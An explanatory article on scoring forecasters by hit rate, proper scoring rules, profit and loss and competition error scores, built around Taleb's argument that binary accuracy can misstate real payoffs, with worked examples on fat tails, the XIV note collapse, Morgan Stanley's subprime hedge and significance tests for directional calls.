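# Scoring forecasters by profit and loss, by correct calls and by proper scoring rules: which measure suits which payoff

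## What forecasters are scored for, and why the scores disagree

Forecast evaluation means grading predictions once the outcome is known. Weather services were arguing about how to do it more than a century ago. It is now also done by economists, investors, intelligence analysts and researchers who test language models on prediction markets (exchanges where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens). An evaluator can count how many yes-or-no calls were correct, grade stated probabilities with a formula, measure how far numerical forecasts were from the actual figures, or add up the money made by acting on the forecasts. These measures can rank the same forecasters in opposite orders over the same period.

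### A trader who expects a rise and bets on a fall

In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2020) shows how this happens with a story from his time as an options trader. A manager asks a trader whether the market is going up or down, and the trader confidently answers "up". The manager looks at the firm's positions and is angry to find that the trader is short, meaning the position gains if the market falls. The trader sees no contradiction, because a rise is more likely but a fall, if it comes, could be very large.

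Taleb first told the story in a 2001 book, and *Fooled By Randomness* (2017), a page of reading notes on that book, reproduces the numbers. Over the next week the market has a 70% chance of rising, by 1% on average, and a 30% chance of falling, by 10% on average. Weighting each move by its probability gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3. Someone who owns the market would lose 2.3% on average over the week, and someone who is short would gain as much. This result depends on the size of the fall. If the average fall were 2%, the sum would be 0.7 − 0.6 = +0.1, and the short position would lose money on average even though the forecast was still 70%.

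Suppose three people face this market for 100 weeks with the same fixed stake each week, and the market rises in exactly 70 of those weeks. Profit is in percentage points of the stake.

| Person | Stated chance of a rise | Position | Correct calls | Average squared error (lower is better) | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trader | 70% | Short | 70 | 0.21 | +230 |
| A buyer | 70% | Owns the market | 70 | 0.21 | −230 |
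| A pessimist | 30% | Short | 30 | 0.37 | +230 |

The buyer beats the pessimist on correct calls and squared error, but the pessimist beats the buyer on profit. The trader does well on every measure, so good probabilities and good profits are compatible. But neither accuracy measure distinguishes the trader from the buyer, who lost 230, and profit doesn't distinguish the trader from the pessimist, who had the odds backwards. The calculation also assumes that the trader has enough money to withstand a run of losses. A short position here loses in seven weeks out of ten, and the chance that it loses in every one of the first ten weeks is about 3%.

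### The terms

A *forecast* can be a yes-or-no call ("the index will rise this week"), a probability ("70%"), a single figure ("up 1%") or a range. An *event* either happens or does not, so somebody has to define in advance what counts as its happening. For example, "the market does badly" becomes an event once it is defined as "the index closes lower on Friday than on Monday".

The *payoff function*, g(x), gives what someone gains or loses when the forecast quantity turns out to be x. For the short trader it is g(x) = −x. Many payoff functions are nonlinear. In *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions*, Taleb tells of a ski resort owner in Lebanon who left $100 at a shrine and wished for snow. So much fell that avalanches and stranded cars closed the resort, and the owner said $25 would have been the right amount. Income at the resort rises with snowfall up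 to a point and then collapses, so a forecast of "snow" would have been correct but not much help.

A *binary payoff* has only two possible amounts, as with a contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins and nothing otherwise. Taleb also counts casino bets and whether a single patient survives a set period. He excludes how long the patient survives and the economic effect of an election, because both vary in size. An *open-ended payoff* grows with the size of the outcome and has no practical upper limit. Examples are earthquake damage, the sales of a new product and war deaths. War deaths do have a ceiling in principle, but it is so high that Taleb ignores it.

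The *expected value* of a gamble is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Taleb, in *Real Life Is Not a Casino*, describes a publisher who thinks a book will flop but is happy to publish it. If, to use invented numbers, the book has a 95% chance of losing $20,000 and a 5% chance of earning $1 million, its expected value is −$19,000 + $50,000, or a gain of $31,000. An adviser who called every such book a flop would be right 19 times in 20, but a publisher who followed the advice would publish none of them and miss that expected gain.

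How much a call and a payoff can differ depends on the tails of the distribution, meaning how likely extreme values are. In a *thin-tailed* distribution, no single observation can dominate the total. The tallest of a thousand people, for example, adds little to their combined height. In a *fat-tailed* distribution, a few extreme observations can dominate, as when one bestseller among a thousand books outsells hundreds of the others combined. The *tail index*, α, measures how quickly the probability of extreme values falls. For a large threshold K, P(X > K) ≈ L·K^(−α), where L is a constant, so doubling the threshold divides the probability by about 2^α. That is a factor of 8 when α = 3, but little more than 2 when α = 1.16, the value Taleb attaches to the familiar pattern in which 20% of people own 80% of the land. On a bell curve, moving from two standard deviations to four cuts the probability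 about 700-fold.

By the *law of large numbers*, the average result over many independent repetitions of the same gamble settles near the expected value, which is why people trust track records. With binary payoffs it settles fast. Taleb calculates that the chance of 1,000 fair coin tosses producing 50% more heads than expected is below one in 10^18. With fat-tailed payoffs, one result can outweigh all the others, so the average may take a very long time to settle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* cautions that such laws assume the trials are independent and alike, which can only be postulated, not known. This matters little for coin tosses, but it is a real problem for a series of political forecasts that all depend on the same election.

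Finally, a *scoring rule* is a formula that grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. Under the squared-error rule in the table above, a forecaster who puts the chance of a rise at 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the rise happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not.

### Four families of measure

The simplest measure is the *hit rate*, the share of yes-or-no calls that came true. It ignores confidence. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), a test of language models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, gives the example of one model that puts an event's probability at 0.55 and another that puts it at 0.95. Both count as a yes, so they receive the same score.

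*Proper scoring rules* grade the probability itself. A rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. The Brier score, the best known, averages the squared errors just described. The log score, the main alternative, takes the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

*Cumulative profit and loss* (P&L) is the running total of what a forecaster's positions earned and lost. The version relevant here has a *survival condition*, under which the total stops permanently once it falls to a set level, such as bankruptcy, and later successes don't count.

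*Competition error scores* measure how far a forecast number was from the actual one, usually rescaled so that errors in tonnes and errors in dollars can be averaged together. The M competitions, a long-running series led by the researcher Spyros Makridakis, use such scores.

### Where the comparison comes from

The oldest worry in this field was that forecasters would cheat. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) describes how forecasters at the US Weather Bureau and elsewhere hedged, or "played the system", by putting down something other than what they expected, because it was often easier to work out how a forecast would affect the score than to work out the weather. Brier's remedy was to have them state probabilities and to grade these by squared error, so that a forecaster who wrote down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would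 get a worse score. The Bureau tried the score for several months on six-hour rain forecasts. It met some criticism, part of which Brier attributed to forecasters' disillusionment at finding how seldom they could predict rain with much confidence.

Brier also recorded a second complaint, that the forecasts with the best scores may not be the most useful. His new score addressed the gaming of scores but left the second complaint unresolved, and most later disputes over measures stem from it.

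The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti linked belief to payoff by defining a person's probability for an event as the price at which they would exchange a sum of money for a bet on it, a definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who would buy or sell at 70 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the market rises has a 70% belief in a rise. A person whose prices are inconsistent can be made to lose money whatever happens, which bettors call a Dutch book. Suppose someone prices a win by team A at 30 cents, a win by team B at 30 cents, and a win by either at 50 cents. An opponent can sell them the two separate tickets for 60 cents, buy the combined one for 50, and keep 10 cents whoever wins. The definition has known weaknesses, since a person may refuse to bet at all, or may want more to sell a ticket than they would pay to buy it.

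De Finetti's ticket pays a fixed sum, and this is the feature that matters for choosing a measure. Taleb accepts that a belief is equivalent to such a ticket and bases his whole objection on that equivalence. He argues that a record of good beliefs is therefore a record on fixed-sum tickets, and that performance on those does not carry over to exposures whose size can vary.

Taleb and Tetlock (2013) made an earlier version of this argument in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*. Philip Tetlock is a psychologist who runs forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to give the best probabilities for world events. The paper separated "binaries" from "vanilla" exposures, a traders' word for ordinary options with open-ended payoffs, and warned that hedging vanilla exposures with binaries can be disastrous. One of its examples, reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Difference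 between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, is the First World War. A few observers foresaw a war between the European powers, but virtually nobody foresaw that it would kill twenty million people. Taleb and Tetlock later disagreed about what tournaments can teach about rare disasters.

Taleb's 2020 paper, which appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, goes further and passes a verdict on each measure in turn.

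| Measure | Taleb's verdict |
|---|---|
| Cumulative P&L | Suits real-world distributions, particularly with a survival condition |
| Hit rate | Misrepresents performance under fat tails; works only for binary bets or thin-tailed quantities |
| Brier score | Misrepresents performance under fat tails; takes no account of the size of outcomes |
| Point-forecast error in the M4 competition (2018) | Reflects precision, which is not exactly real-world performance, but follows the distribution of the quantity itself |
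| M4 score for ranges | Reflects how precisely forecasters judge their own uncertainty |
| Score Taleb proposed for the M5 competition, which adds forecasts of the highest and lowest values | Reflects both precision and survival |

Taleb supports these claims with derivations and worked examples, not with the records of actual forecasters, so they still need testing. Some of the mathematics is beyond dispute. No single disaster can dominate a Brier score, because the squared error between a probability and an outcome can never exceed 1. This limit hides the size of the disaster but, as Taleb grants, it also lets the score settle after far fewer forecasts than P&L does, so whether it is a fault depends on the score's purpose. The boldest claim in the paper is that, under some distributions, a good record on yes-or-no forecasts may indicate worse real performance.

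Evidence from real forecasters is mixed. The organisers of the M6 competition asked teams to predict the relative performance of financial assets and to build portfolios from their predictions. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) reports no connection between the forecasting and investment scores across all submissions, and the best forecasters built relatively inefficient portfolios on average. This supports Taleb less than it seems to, because a forecast can earn money only if someone acts on it, and the teams seem to have made little use of theirs. They gave assets much the same weights however well they could forecast them, and the organisers concluded that most teams had probably worked on the two tasks separately.

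The measures agreed on the 2024 US elections. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compared exchanges, bookmakers and poll-based statistical models by Brier score and by whether a trader could have profited from each model's forecasts. In the national race and the battleground states, both tests ranked the exchanges first, the bookmakers second and the models last. The contracts had a binary payoff, so the size of the outcome could not make the two rankings differ. Rankings can still differ on binary contracts because profit also depends on the market price. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) constructs a case in which the forecaster with the better Brier score earns less, and *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) examines how forecasters can be more accurate than the market and still lose money.

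Anyone choosing a measure or judging a record should first write down the payoff, g(x), for the person who will use the forecasts, which is the step the trader's manager got wrong. That payoff determines which measure to use. The next step is to ask, as Brier did, how a forecaster could raise the score without forecasting any better. The last is to check the number of forecasts, because a short record can mislead even when the measure is well chosen. For example, a fund that earns a little every month but has a 1% chance each month of a ruinous loss has about a 55% chance of going five years without one. In that case even its P&L, the measure Taleb rates highest, would look flawless.

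## Write down the payoff before choosing a measure

Writing down g(x) means naming the person who will use the forecast, the quantity x and the period, then stating what that person gains or loses at each possible value of x. Derivatives traders do this routinely because each contract has a term sheet that fixes the payment for every outcome. Taleb argues that this makes the differences between payoffs hard to miss. Most people who use forecasts have no such document, but they can draft a rough one by answering four questions.

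1. What does the user gain or lose at an ordinary outcome, at a bad one, and at the worst one anybody can describe?
2. If the event happens, is the amount fixed, or does it grow with the size of the outcome?
3. Can the user adjust how much to do, or only choose between acting and not acting?
4. Could a loss, or a run of losses, stop the user from carrying on?

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that a river will rise above three metres this week. Two friends have a $20 bet on it. A householder can pay $200 for flood boards that would prevent $5,000 of damage. An insurer must pay for whatever damage the water does in the town. An uninsured shop owner keeps all the stock in a cellar, and one bad flood would close the business for good. They all use the same forecast, but these four situations have different kinds of payoff.

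| Kind of payoff | How the amount behaves | River example | What the user needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | One fixed sum if the event happens, another if it does not | The friends' bet | The probability |
| Act-or-not | A fixed cost of acting, set against a fixed loss | The householder's flood boards | Whether the probability is above the action threshold, here 200/5,000 = 4% |
| Size-dependent | The amount changes with x | The insurer's claims | How likely each size of flood is |
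| Survival-limited | Any of the above, but a large enough loss ends the sequence | The shop owner's cellar | All of that, plus the chance of ruin |

A payoff that depends on size is not always dangerous. A baker's profit depends on the day's demand for bread, which is thin-tailed. The insurer's payoff is open-ended, so the tail of the damage distribution matters much more. A badly written contract can also create the wrong kind of payoff. Taleb's example is a health policy that pays the same lump sum for any illness that counts as "very ill", however grave, and nothing otherwise.

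### From a probability to an expected payoff

The usual mistake is to treat a size-dependent payoff as if it were binary. An analyst estimates the chance that damage will exceed some threshold K, multiplies it by the damage at K, and takes the result for the expected damage. Taleb compares this shortcut, I₂, with the correct figure, I₁. Here f(x) is the probability density of x:

I₁ = ∫ g(x) f(x) dx, taken from K to infinity

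I₂ = g(K) · P(X > K)

I₁ and I₂ are equal if g is constant above K, which makes the payoff binary. If g rises above K, the shortcut I₂ is too low because it treats every flood above the threshold as if the water had only just reached it. The size of the error depends on the tail. For g(x) = x, the ratio I₁/I₂ is the average outcome among those above K, divided by K.

Take a bell curve, or Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its density φ(x) has slope −xφ(x), so the integral of xφ(x) from K upwards is just φ(K), and

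I₁/I₂ = φ(K) / (K · P(X > K)).

For large K, P(X > K) gets very close to φ(K)/K, so the ratio tends to 1. A Gaussian quantity that passes a high threshold therefore seldom exceeds it by much.

Now take a Pareto distribution, the standard fat-tailed case, with P(X > K) = K^(−α) and density αx^(−α−1) for values above 1. Then

I₁ = ∫ αx^(−α) dx = (α/(α−1)) · K^(1−α)

I₂ = K · K^(−α) = K^(1−α)

I₁/I₂ = α/(α−1).

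K cancels out, so the gap is the same for very rare events as for common ones. The formula holds only for α > 1, because otherwise the expected payoff is infinite.

| Distribution | I₁/I₂ when P(X > K) = 1/10 | I₁/I₂ when P(X > K) = 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.36 | 1.08 |
| Pareto, α = 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Pareto, α = 1.16 | 7.25 | 7.25 |
| Pareto, α = 1.1 | 11 | 11 |

The Gaussian figures are Taleb's, who cut off the later digits; they round to 1.37 and 1.09.

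Suppose a town has a 1% chance each year of flood damage above $10 million. Multiplying the probability by the threshold gives an expected cost of $100,000 a year. If the damage has a Pareto tail with α = 3, the expected cost is actually $150,000, and with α = 1.16 it is $725,000. In the second case, an insurer who charged $100,000 would lose an average of $625,000 a year even if its probability estimate were exactly right.

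An analyst who uses a single best guess for α will tend to underestimate the expected payoff, even if the guess is right on average. If α is equally likely to be 1.1 or 1.3, the ratios are 11 and 4.3, which average 7.7. At the midpoint, α = 1.2, the ratio is 6.

Lenders make a similar mistake when they multiply the chance of default by the share of the loan they expect to lose. Taleb objects that they use the collateral's overall average value instead of its average value when borrowers default. He reckons that after the foreclosures of 2007 most collateral was worth about a third of what lenders had expected. On a $100,000 loan with a 2% chance of default, secured on a house that should fetch $90,000, the expected loss looks like $200. If the house would fetch only $30,000 in a default, the expected loss is $1,400.

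Taleb also turns the ratio into a "corrected" probability, which an analyst would have to put into the shortcut to get the right answer. With α = 1.1, a 10% event has a corrected probability of 110%. A probability can't exceed 100%, so the figure is a multiplier on money. He uses it against psychologists who conclude that people overestimate rare dangers such as floods and botulism. He argues that people may be including the severity of the danger in their answers. The arithmetic shows that such answers could be sensible, but he has no experimental evidence that people reason this way.

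### When the probability falls and the payoff rises

The shortcut at least moves with the probability. More uncertainty about an outcome, though, can lower the probability of success and raise the expected payoff at the same time. Consider a start-up whose future value X averages X₀, and suppose the logarithm of X follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. This is a lognormal distribution, and it can be written as

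X = X₀ · exp(σZ − σ²/2),

where Z is a standard Gaussian variable. The term −σ²/2 holds the average at X₀ while σ changes. (Taleb's paper misprints this term but gets the right results.)

X exceeds X₀ whenever Z exceeds σ/2. The chance of that is Φ(−σ/2), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, and it falls as σ rises. The expected payoff from outcomes above X₀ also weights each outcome by its value. For a lognormal, this weighting shifts the bell curve for Z to the right by σ, so the expected payoff from those outcomes is X₀ · Φ(σ/2), which grows as σ rises.

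| σ | Chance that X exceeds X₀ | Expected payoff from outcomes above X₀ | Average value when X exceeds X₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.60 X₀ | 1.5 X₀ |
| 1 | 31% | 0.69 X₀ | 2.2 X₀ |
| 2 | 16% | 0.84 X₀ | 5.3 X₀ |
| 4 | 2% | 0.98 X₀ | 43 X₀ |

An adviser who predicts that every such company will end up worth less than X₀ is right 60% of the time when σ is 0.5 and 98% of the time when σ is 4. Yet an investor who pays X₀ breaks even on average in every row. Taleb compares this to venture capital, where riskier projects succeed less often but pay more when they do. He adds that the expectation can go to infinity, but in this example the expected payoff can never exceed X₀, and only the average among the successes grows without limit.

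Option traders know the effect well. A call option with strike K pays the amount by which a price ends above K, while a binary option with the same strike pays a fixed sum if the price ends above K. As σ rises in the example, a binary option struck at X₀ loses nearly all its value, while the expected payoff of the call climbs from 0.20 X₀ to 0.95 X₀. Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) states the general rule that fatter tails lower the value of the binary option and raise the value of the call.

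Whether the rule holds depends on the strike. Suppose the bell curve is replaced with a fat-tailed curve that has the same standard deviation, such as Student's t with three degrees of freedom, for which α = 3. The rule holds at a strike two standard deviations above the mean, where the probability of exceeding the strike falls from 2.3% to 2.0% and the expected payoff of the call nearly triples. At three standard deviations both rise, and the probability is five times as high. At one standard deviation both fall. Knowing that the tails are fatter is therefore not enough to tell which way a probability will move, and a user whose payoff depends on size has to calculate both the probability and the expected payoff.

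### Forecasting the wrong average

The forecast and the contract may also concern different quantities. Taleb imagines a fund with the daily payoff g(x) = 1 − x², where x is the day's price move in standard deviations. This resembles a variance swap, a contract on how much a price fluctuates. The fund makes money on days when the price moves by less than one standard deviation in either direction, and loses money when it moves by more. Its managers forecast that the average size of the daily move will be below one standard deviation.

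| | Daily moves | Average size | Daily payoffs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady week | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.71 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | +2 |
| Jump week | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 0.71 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −24 | −18 |

The forecast is correct in both weeks, but the payoff depends on the square of each move, and the average squared move is 0.71 in the steady week and 3.57 in the jump week. If the managers had forecast that the average *squared* move would be below 1, they would have been right about the steady week and wrong about the jump week, matching their profit and loss. They could have seen from the formula for g(x) that they were forecasting the wrong quantity, so the example is not really a case against forecasting.

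They could also have changed the payoff formula, g(x). Taleb holds that risk management is about changing g(x), not making good forecasts. If the fund had bought protection that limited any day's loss to 5, it would have earned 1 in the jump week, minus the price of the protection, with the same forecast.

### The XIV note

Taleb offers this formula as a simplified model of XIV, an investment that collapsed in February 2018. He says that the volatility forecast behind XIV was correct, and that it went bust because its payoff was nonlinear. The legal and regulatory record supports his general point but shows a different mechanism for the collapse.

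XIV was an exchange-traded note issued by the bank Credit Suisse, a debt security that investors could buy and sell like a share. *Set Capital LLC v. Credit Suisse Group AG* (2021), a Second Circuit appeal ruling in a lawsuit by investors, describes how it worked, based on the facts in their complaint. XIV moved in the opposite direction to an index of futures on the VIX, a measure of how volatile traders expect the US stock market to be. If the index rose 10% in a day, XIV fell about 10%. Its daily payoff was therefore a straight line in the index, not 1 − x². XIV followed a formula and made no predictions, while its holders were betting that the market would stay calm.

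For most of 2010 to 2018 they were right, and the note climbed, with sharp drops in 2011, 2015 and 2016. Then on 5 February 2018 the S&P 500 share index fell about 4% and the VIX rose 115%, according to the US markets regulator, the SEC (2021). *Inverse VIX ETN Shuts Down* (2018) gives XIV's net asset value as $115.55 on the Friday before and $4.22 on the Monday, a fall of 96%. Some accounts put the fall nearer 85% because they use the market price. *XIV hedging rule helped protect Credit Suisse* reports that this price went from $109 to $15 after hours.

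At $4.22, the note would have had to rise about 27-fold to recover, but its terms let Credit Suisse end it after a one-day fall of 80% or more. The bank did so and paid holders $5.99 a note. The investors put their total losses at about $1.8 billion. Anyone who checked the prospectus to see whether a loss could end the sequence would have found the termination clause and a warning that the "long term expected value of your ETNs is zero".

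A 4% fall in shares usually raises the price of volatility futures by 15–25%, according to the investors' complaint, but this time the price doubled. The Bank for International Settlements' *The equity market turbulence of 5 February* (2018) traces much of the extra rise to notes and funds of this type. After a rise in volatility, their issuers had to buy VIX futures at the end of the day. Other traders knew this and bid prices up beforehand, which forced the issuers to buy still more. The holders' loss therefore depended partly on how many other people had made the same bet, which a forecast of the economy or of share prices would have missed. The investors also accused Credit Suisse of engineering the collapse for profit. The Second Circuit revived part of their case without deciding whether that was true.

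### Morgan Stanley's housing hedge

The payoff was nonlinear for Morgan Stanley, whose traders bet against US subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) before the crash and lost billions when it came. *More subprime writedowns at Morgan Stanley* describes the trade. The traders bet about $2 billion against low-rated mortgage securities. Keeping such a bet open costs money, so to cover the cost they bought about $14 billion of top-rated slices of subprime debt. These paid a steady income and would lose value only if mortgage losses became very severe.

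If mortgage losses are moderate, the bet gains and the top-rated slices hold their value. In a severe crash, the gain on the bet stops at about $2 billion, because the low-rated securities cannot fall below zero, while the $14 billion holding of top-rated slices starts to lose value. A fall of one-seventh in that holding cancels the largest possible gain on the bet, and each further fall of 10% of its original value costs another $1.4 billion.

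That is roughly what happened. *Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch reveal billions more subprime damage* quotes Colm Kelleher, Morgan Stanley's chief financial officer, explaining in November 2007 that the traders had expected a certain range of losses but "that range was burned through by market action". In Morgan Stanley's *Q4 FY2007 Earnings Call Transcript* (2007), chief executive John Mack says the desk kept the position instead of paying to get out because it believed its hedges were adequate. Morgan Stanley (2007) reported $9.4 billion of mortgage writedowns for that quarter, $7.8 billion of them on US subprime trading positions. Taleb rounds the loss to $10 billion and draws the trade as a combination of options, which has the right payoff shape but isn't what the desk held.

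The traders would have scored well on whether subprime mortgages were heading for trouble, but they misjudged how much trouble. The bank had bet on a fall, yet it stood to lose money if the fall was extreme, and the worst case was not hard to work out. In an earlier statement, Morgan Stanley (2007) put its net subprime exposure at the end of August at $10.4 billion, defined as what it would lose if everything defaulted and it recovered nothing.

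### Decisions that are yes or no

Many real decisions are yes or no, such as whether a surgeon should operate or a council should close a road. A probability is enough for these decisions when the amounts at stake are fixed. The householder with the flood boards only has to know whether the chance of a flood is above 4%, and a forecast of the exact water level would add nothing.

In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) defend forecasting tournaments by arguing that forecasters should supply accurate probabilities and policymakers should decide how high a probability triggers an alarm. In their illustrative model, a policymaker who wants to catch half of all real threats gets false alarms in 16% of harmless cases with the best forecasters and 31% with ordinary ones. Better probabilities help at any alarm threshold, so forecasters don't need to know the policymaker's payoff.

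But the policymaker does need to know it, and the payoff can depend on size even when the choice is yes or no. Suppose the chance of a flood is 3%. If a flood always does $5,000 of damage, the boards save $150 on average and are not worth $200. If floods range from a wet carpet to a ruined house and the average damage is $12,000, the boards save $360 on average, and the householder should buy them even though the chance of a flood is the same.

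Taleb calls it "highly flawed" to separate probability from payoff. For a threshold K, however, the following is exact:

I₁ = P(X > K) × the average of g(X) when X is above K.

The probability can therefore come from one person and the average damage from another, as long as the second figure is the average damage when the threshold is exceeded, not the damage at the threshold. Combining probabilities for many thresholds is another way to estimate that average. A motor insurer with thousands of past claims knows this average well. It is much harder to estimate for wars and pandemics, and Tetlock and colleagues accept that forecasts of such disasters need a probability for each size of outcome and a different score.

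They also ask what a prudent US president would have done if the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%. If the average damage from a pandemic stayed the same, that revision would multiply the expected damage by ten. This is a larger correction than the factor of about seven from taking size into account when α = 1.16. For a payoff like this, a wrong probability can therefore do as much harm as a wrong estimate of size.

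## Counting correct calls

The hit rate, h, measures one payoff exactly, a bet that wins or loses the same stake s on every call. Over n calls, a forecaster wins s on hn of them and loses s on the other (1 − h)n, so

profit = s·hn − s·(1 − h)n = s × n × (2h − 1).

If the two friends with the river bet make 100 such bets at $20 each and one of them is right 55 times, that friend gains $20 × (55 − 45) = $200. Nothing else about the forecasts would change this figure. The number of calls matters as well as the percentage correct, since 1,000 calls at 55% earn 100 stakes, while 100 calls at 60% earn only 20.

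Taleb accepts the tally for binary bets in general, which is too generous. A bet can have only two possible results and still pay a gain W for a correct call that is far from the loss L for a wrong one. The average profit per call is then hW − (1 − h)L, which is positive only if

h > L/(W + L).

The right-hand side is the *break-even hit rate*, which equals 50% only when W = L. If all the forecasters face the same W and L, the one with the highest hit rate earns the most per call. If the amounts differ between forecasters, one with a lower hit rate can earn more.

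| | Gain when right | Loss when wrong | Hit rate | Break-even hit rate | Average profit per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 1 | 12 | 90% | 12/13 = 92.3% | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 12 = −0.3 |
| Second forecaster | 15 | 1 | 10% | 1/16 = 6.25% | 0.1 × 15 − 0.9 × 1 = +0.6 |

The first forecaster has about a 35% chance of getting all of the first ten calls right. A record like that contains no losses, so an evaluator can't estimate L from it and has to find L in the terms of the contract.

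Traders can also choose their own break-even rate. Suppose a price moves at random, with no drift and no jumps, and a trader closes every position after a gain of W or a loss of L. Before costs, no exit rule makes or loses money on average in such a market, so the trader's hit rate must settle at L/(W + L). With W = 1 and L = 12, a trader with no skill will be right 92.3% of the time, which is more often than the first forecaster in the table.

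Potters and Bouchaud (2008), in *Trend followers lose more often than they gain*, conclude that the share of winning trades reflects a manager's style, not skill. Trend followers buy after a rise, or sell short after a fall, and hold on while the move continues. In the simplest model, the price goes up or down by 1 with equal probability, and the trader buys after a rise and sells at the first fall. Half the trades lose 1, a quarter break even, and the remaining quarter gain an average of 2. The trader wins only 25% of the time, but the expected profit is zero. Someone who took the other side of every trade would win 50% of the time and also make nothing on average.

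### High hit rates without skill

The hit rate ignores confidence, so a 51% call earns the same credit as a 99% one. This can be expensive for a user whose action threshold is far from 50%. Suppose the chance of a flood is 10% in each of 100 weeks, and ten floods come. An adviser who says "no" every week is right 90 times, but a householder who follows the advice suffers 10 × $5,000 = $50,000 of damage. An adviser who says "yes" every week is right only ten times, but the householder would spend 100 × $200 = $20,000 on flood boards. An evaluator can see the problem only by keeping the stated probabilities and checking how often the 51% calls and the 99% calls each came true.

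Rare events make a high hit rate easy. If an event happens 5% of the time, someone who always says "no" will be right 95% of the time. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) faced a milder version of this problem in *HINDCAST*, which tested language models on old Polymarket questions. Of the 3,427 questions in their pool with a yes-or-no result, 2,851 had ended in "no", so a constant "no" would have scored 83%. They kept questions that Reddit users had discussed in advance and balanced the outcomes, which left 106 that ended in "yes" and 110 that ended in "no". On that set a constant "no" scores 51%. One model, Qwen3-8B, got 64.7% when it could search the old Reddit posts, which is a real improvement on 51% but well below the 83% that a constant "no" would have scored on the full pool. Hit rates from question sets with different base rates are therefore not comparable. An evaluator can detect a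 forecaster who always says "no" by counting how many of the events that happened the forecaster had predicted.

Forecasters who pick their own questions can pick easy ones. In this invented example, Ann is better than Ben at both easy and hard questions but has a lower overall hit rate, because most of her questions are hard.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
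| Ann | 19 of 20 (95%) | 52 of 80 (65%) | 71% |
| Ben | 72 of 80 (90%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 83% |

To judge how hard a forecaster's calls were, an evaluator needs a measure of difficulty that the forecaster did not supply, such as the market price just before each call. The surest way to prevent forecasters from choosing easy questions is to give everyone the same ones and count any they skip. The questions also need careful wording, since "the index will not fall 20% this week" is almost always a correct call.

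### Comparing hits with chance

Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, deal with the base-rate problem. They compare the hit rate with the one that the same mix of calls would produce if it had no connection with the outcomes. Let a be the share of calls that were "yes" and b the share of events that happened. Calls unrelated to the outcomes would be right at a rate of

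h₀ = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

For a large number of calls, the test statistic is

z = √n · (h − h₀) / (2√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))).

This rearranges the version in Anatolyev's *Nonparametric Retrospection and Monitoring of Predictability of Financial Returns*. If a forecaster has no skill, z exceeds 1.645 about 5% of the time.

In an example with 100 questions, five events happen. A forecaster says "yes" five times and is right three times, leaving two false alarms, two missed events and 93 correct "no" calls. The hit rate is 96%, barely above the 95% for a constant "no". But h₀ is only 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5%, and z is 5.8. The formula is rough with so few events, but an exact calculation also shows that luck is an unlikely explanation, since five "yes" calls placed at random would catch three or more of the events only about six times in 10,000. The constant "no" gets no score because,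 as Real Statistics' *Pesaran-Timmermann Test* points out, the statistic's numerator and denominator are both zero when every call is the same.

Weather forecasters use a related measure, the Kuipers score, which is the share of events they predicted minus the share of non-events for which they gave a false alarm. Here it is 3/5 − 2/95 = 0.58. *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* relates this score to the value of forecasts to someone making a yes-or-no decision. For a householder whose action threshold equals the base rate, the money saved by following the calls is proportional to the Kuipers score. The difference h − h₀ equals 2b(1 − b) times the score.

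### Weighting calls by the size of the move

A forecaster can pass the Pesaran–Timmermann test and still be of no use to a trader. Suppose a market has the same small average gain on calm days and turbulent ones. On calm days that gain is large relative to the price swings, so the market usually rises. On turbulent days rises and falls are almost equally common. Someone who says "up" on calm days and "down" on turbulent ones can show real skill at predicting direction, but switching between buying and selling gains nothing because the average return doesn't change.

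Anatolyev and Gerko (2005), in *A trading approach to testing for predictability*, therefore weight each call by the return that followed. Let d be +1 for an "up" call and −1 for a "down" call, and let y be the return. Their measure is

EP = average of (d × y) − (average of d) × (average of y).

The first term is the average return of a trader who buys one unit on every "up" and sells one short on every "down". The second is what the same mix of calls would earn if the calls were unrelated to the returns. To test whether EP is above zero, multiply it by √n and divide by √V, where

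V = (1 − d̄²) · Var(y) − 2d̄ · Cov(d, y²)

and d̄ is the average of d. If the forecaster says "up" exactly half the time, V is just the variance of the returns.

In a 100-day example, 90 days have moves of 1% and ten have moves of 10%. Half the moves of each size are upward, and two forecasters each say "up" on half the days.

| | Small moves right | Large moves right | Hit rate | Direction test (z) | Profit in points | Size-weighted test (z) |
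|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 60 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 62% | 2.4 | −30 | −0.9 |
| Second forecaster | 40 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 50% | 0 | +90 | 2.7 |

The forecaster who lost money passes the direction test but fails the size-weighted test, and the forecaster who made money does the opposite. In Anatolyev's simulations, the size-weighted test was also better at detecting returns that depended on earlier returns.

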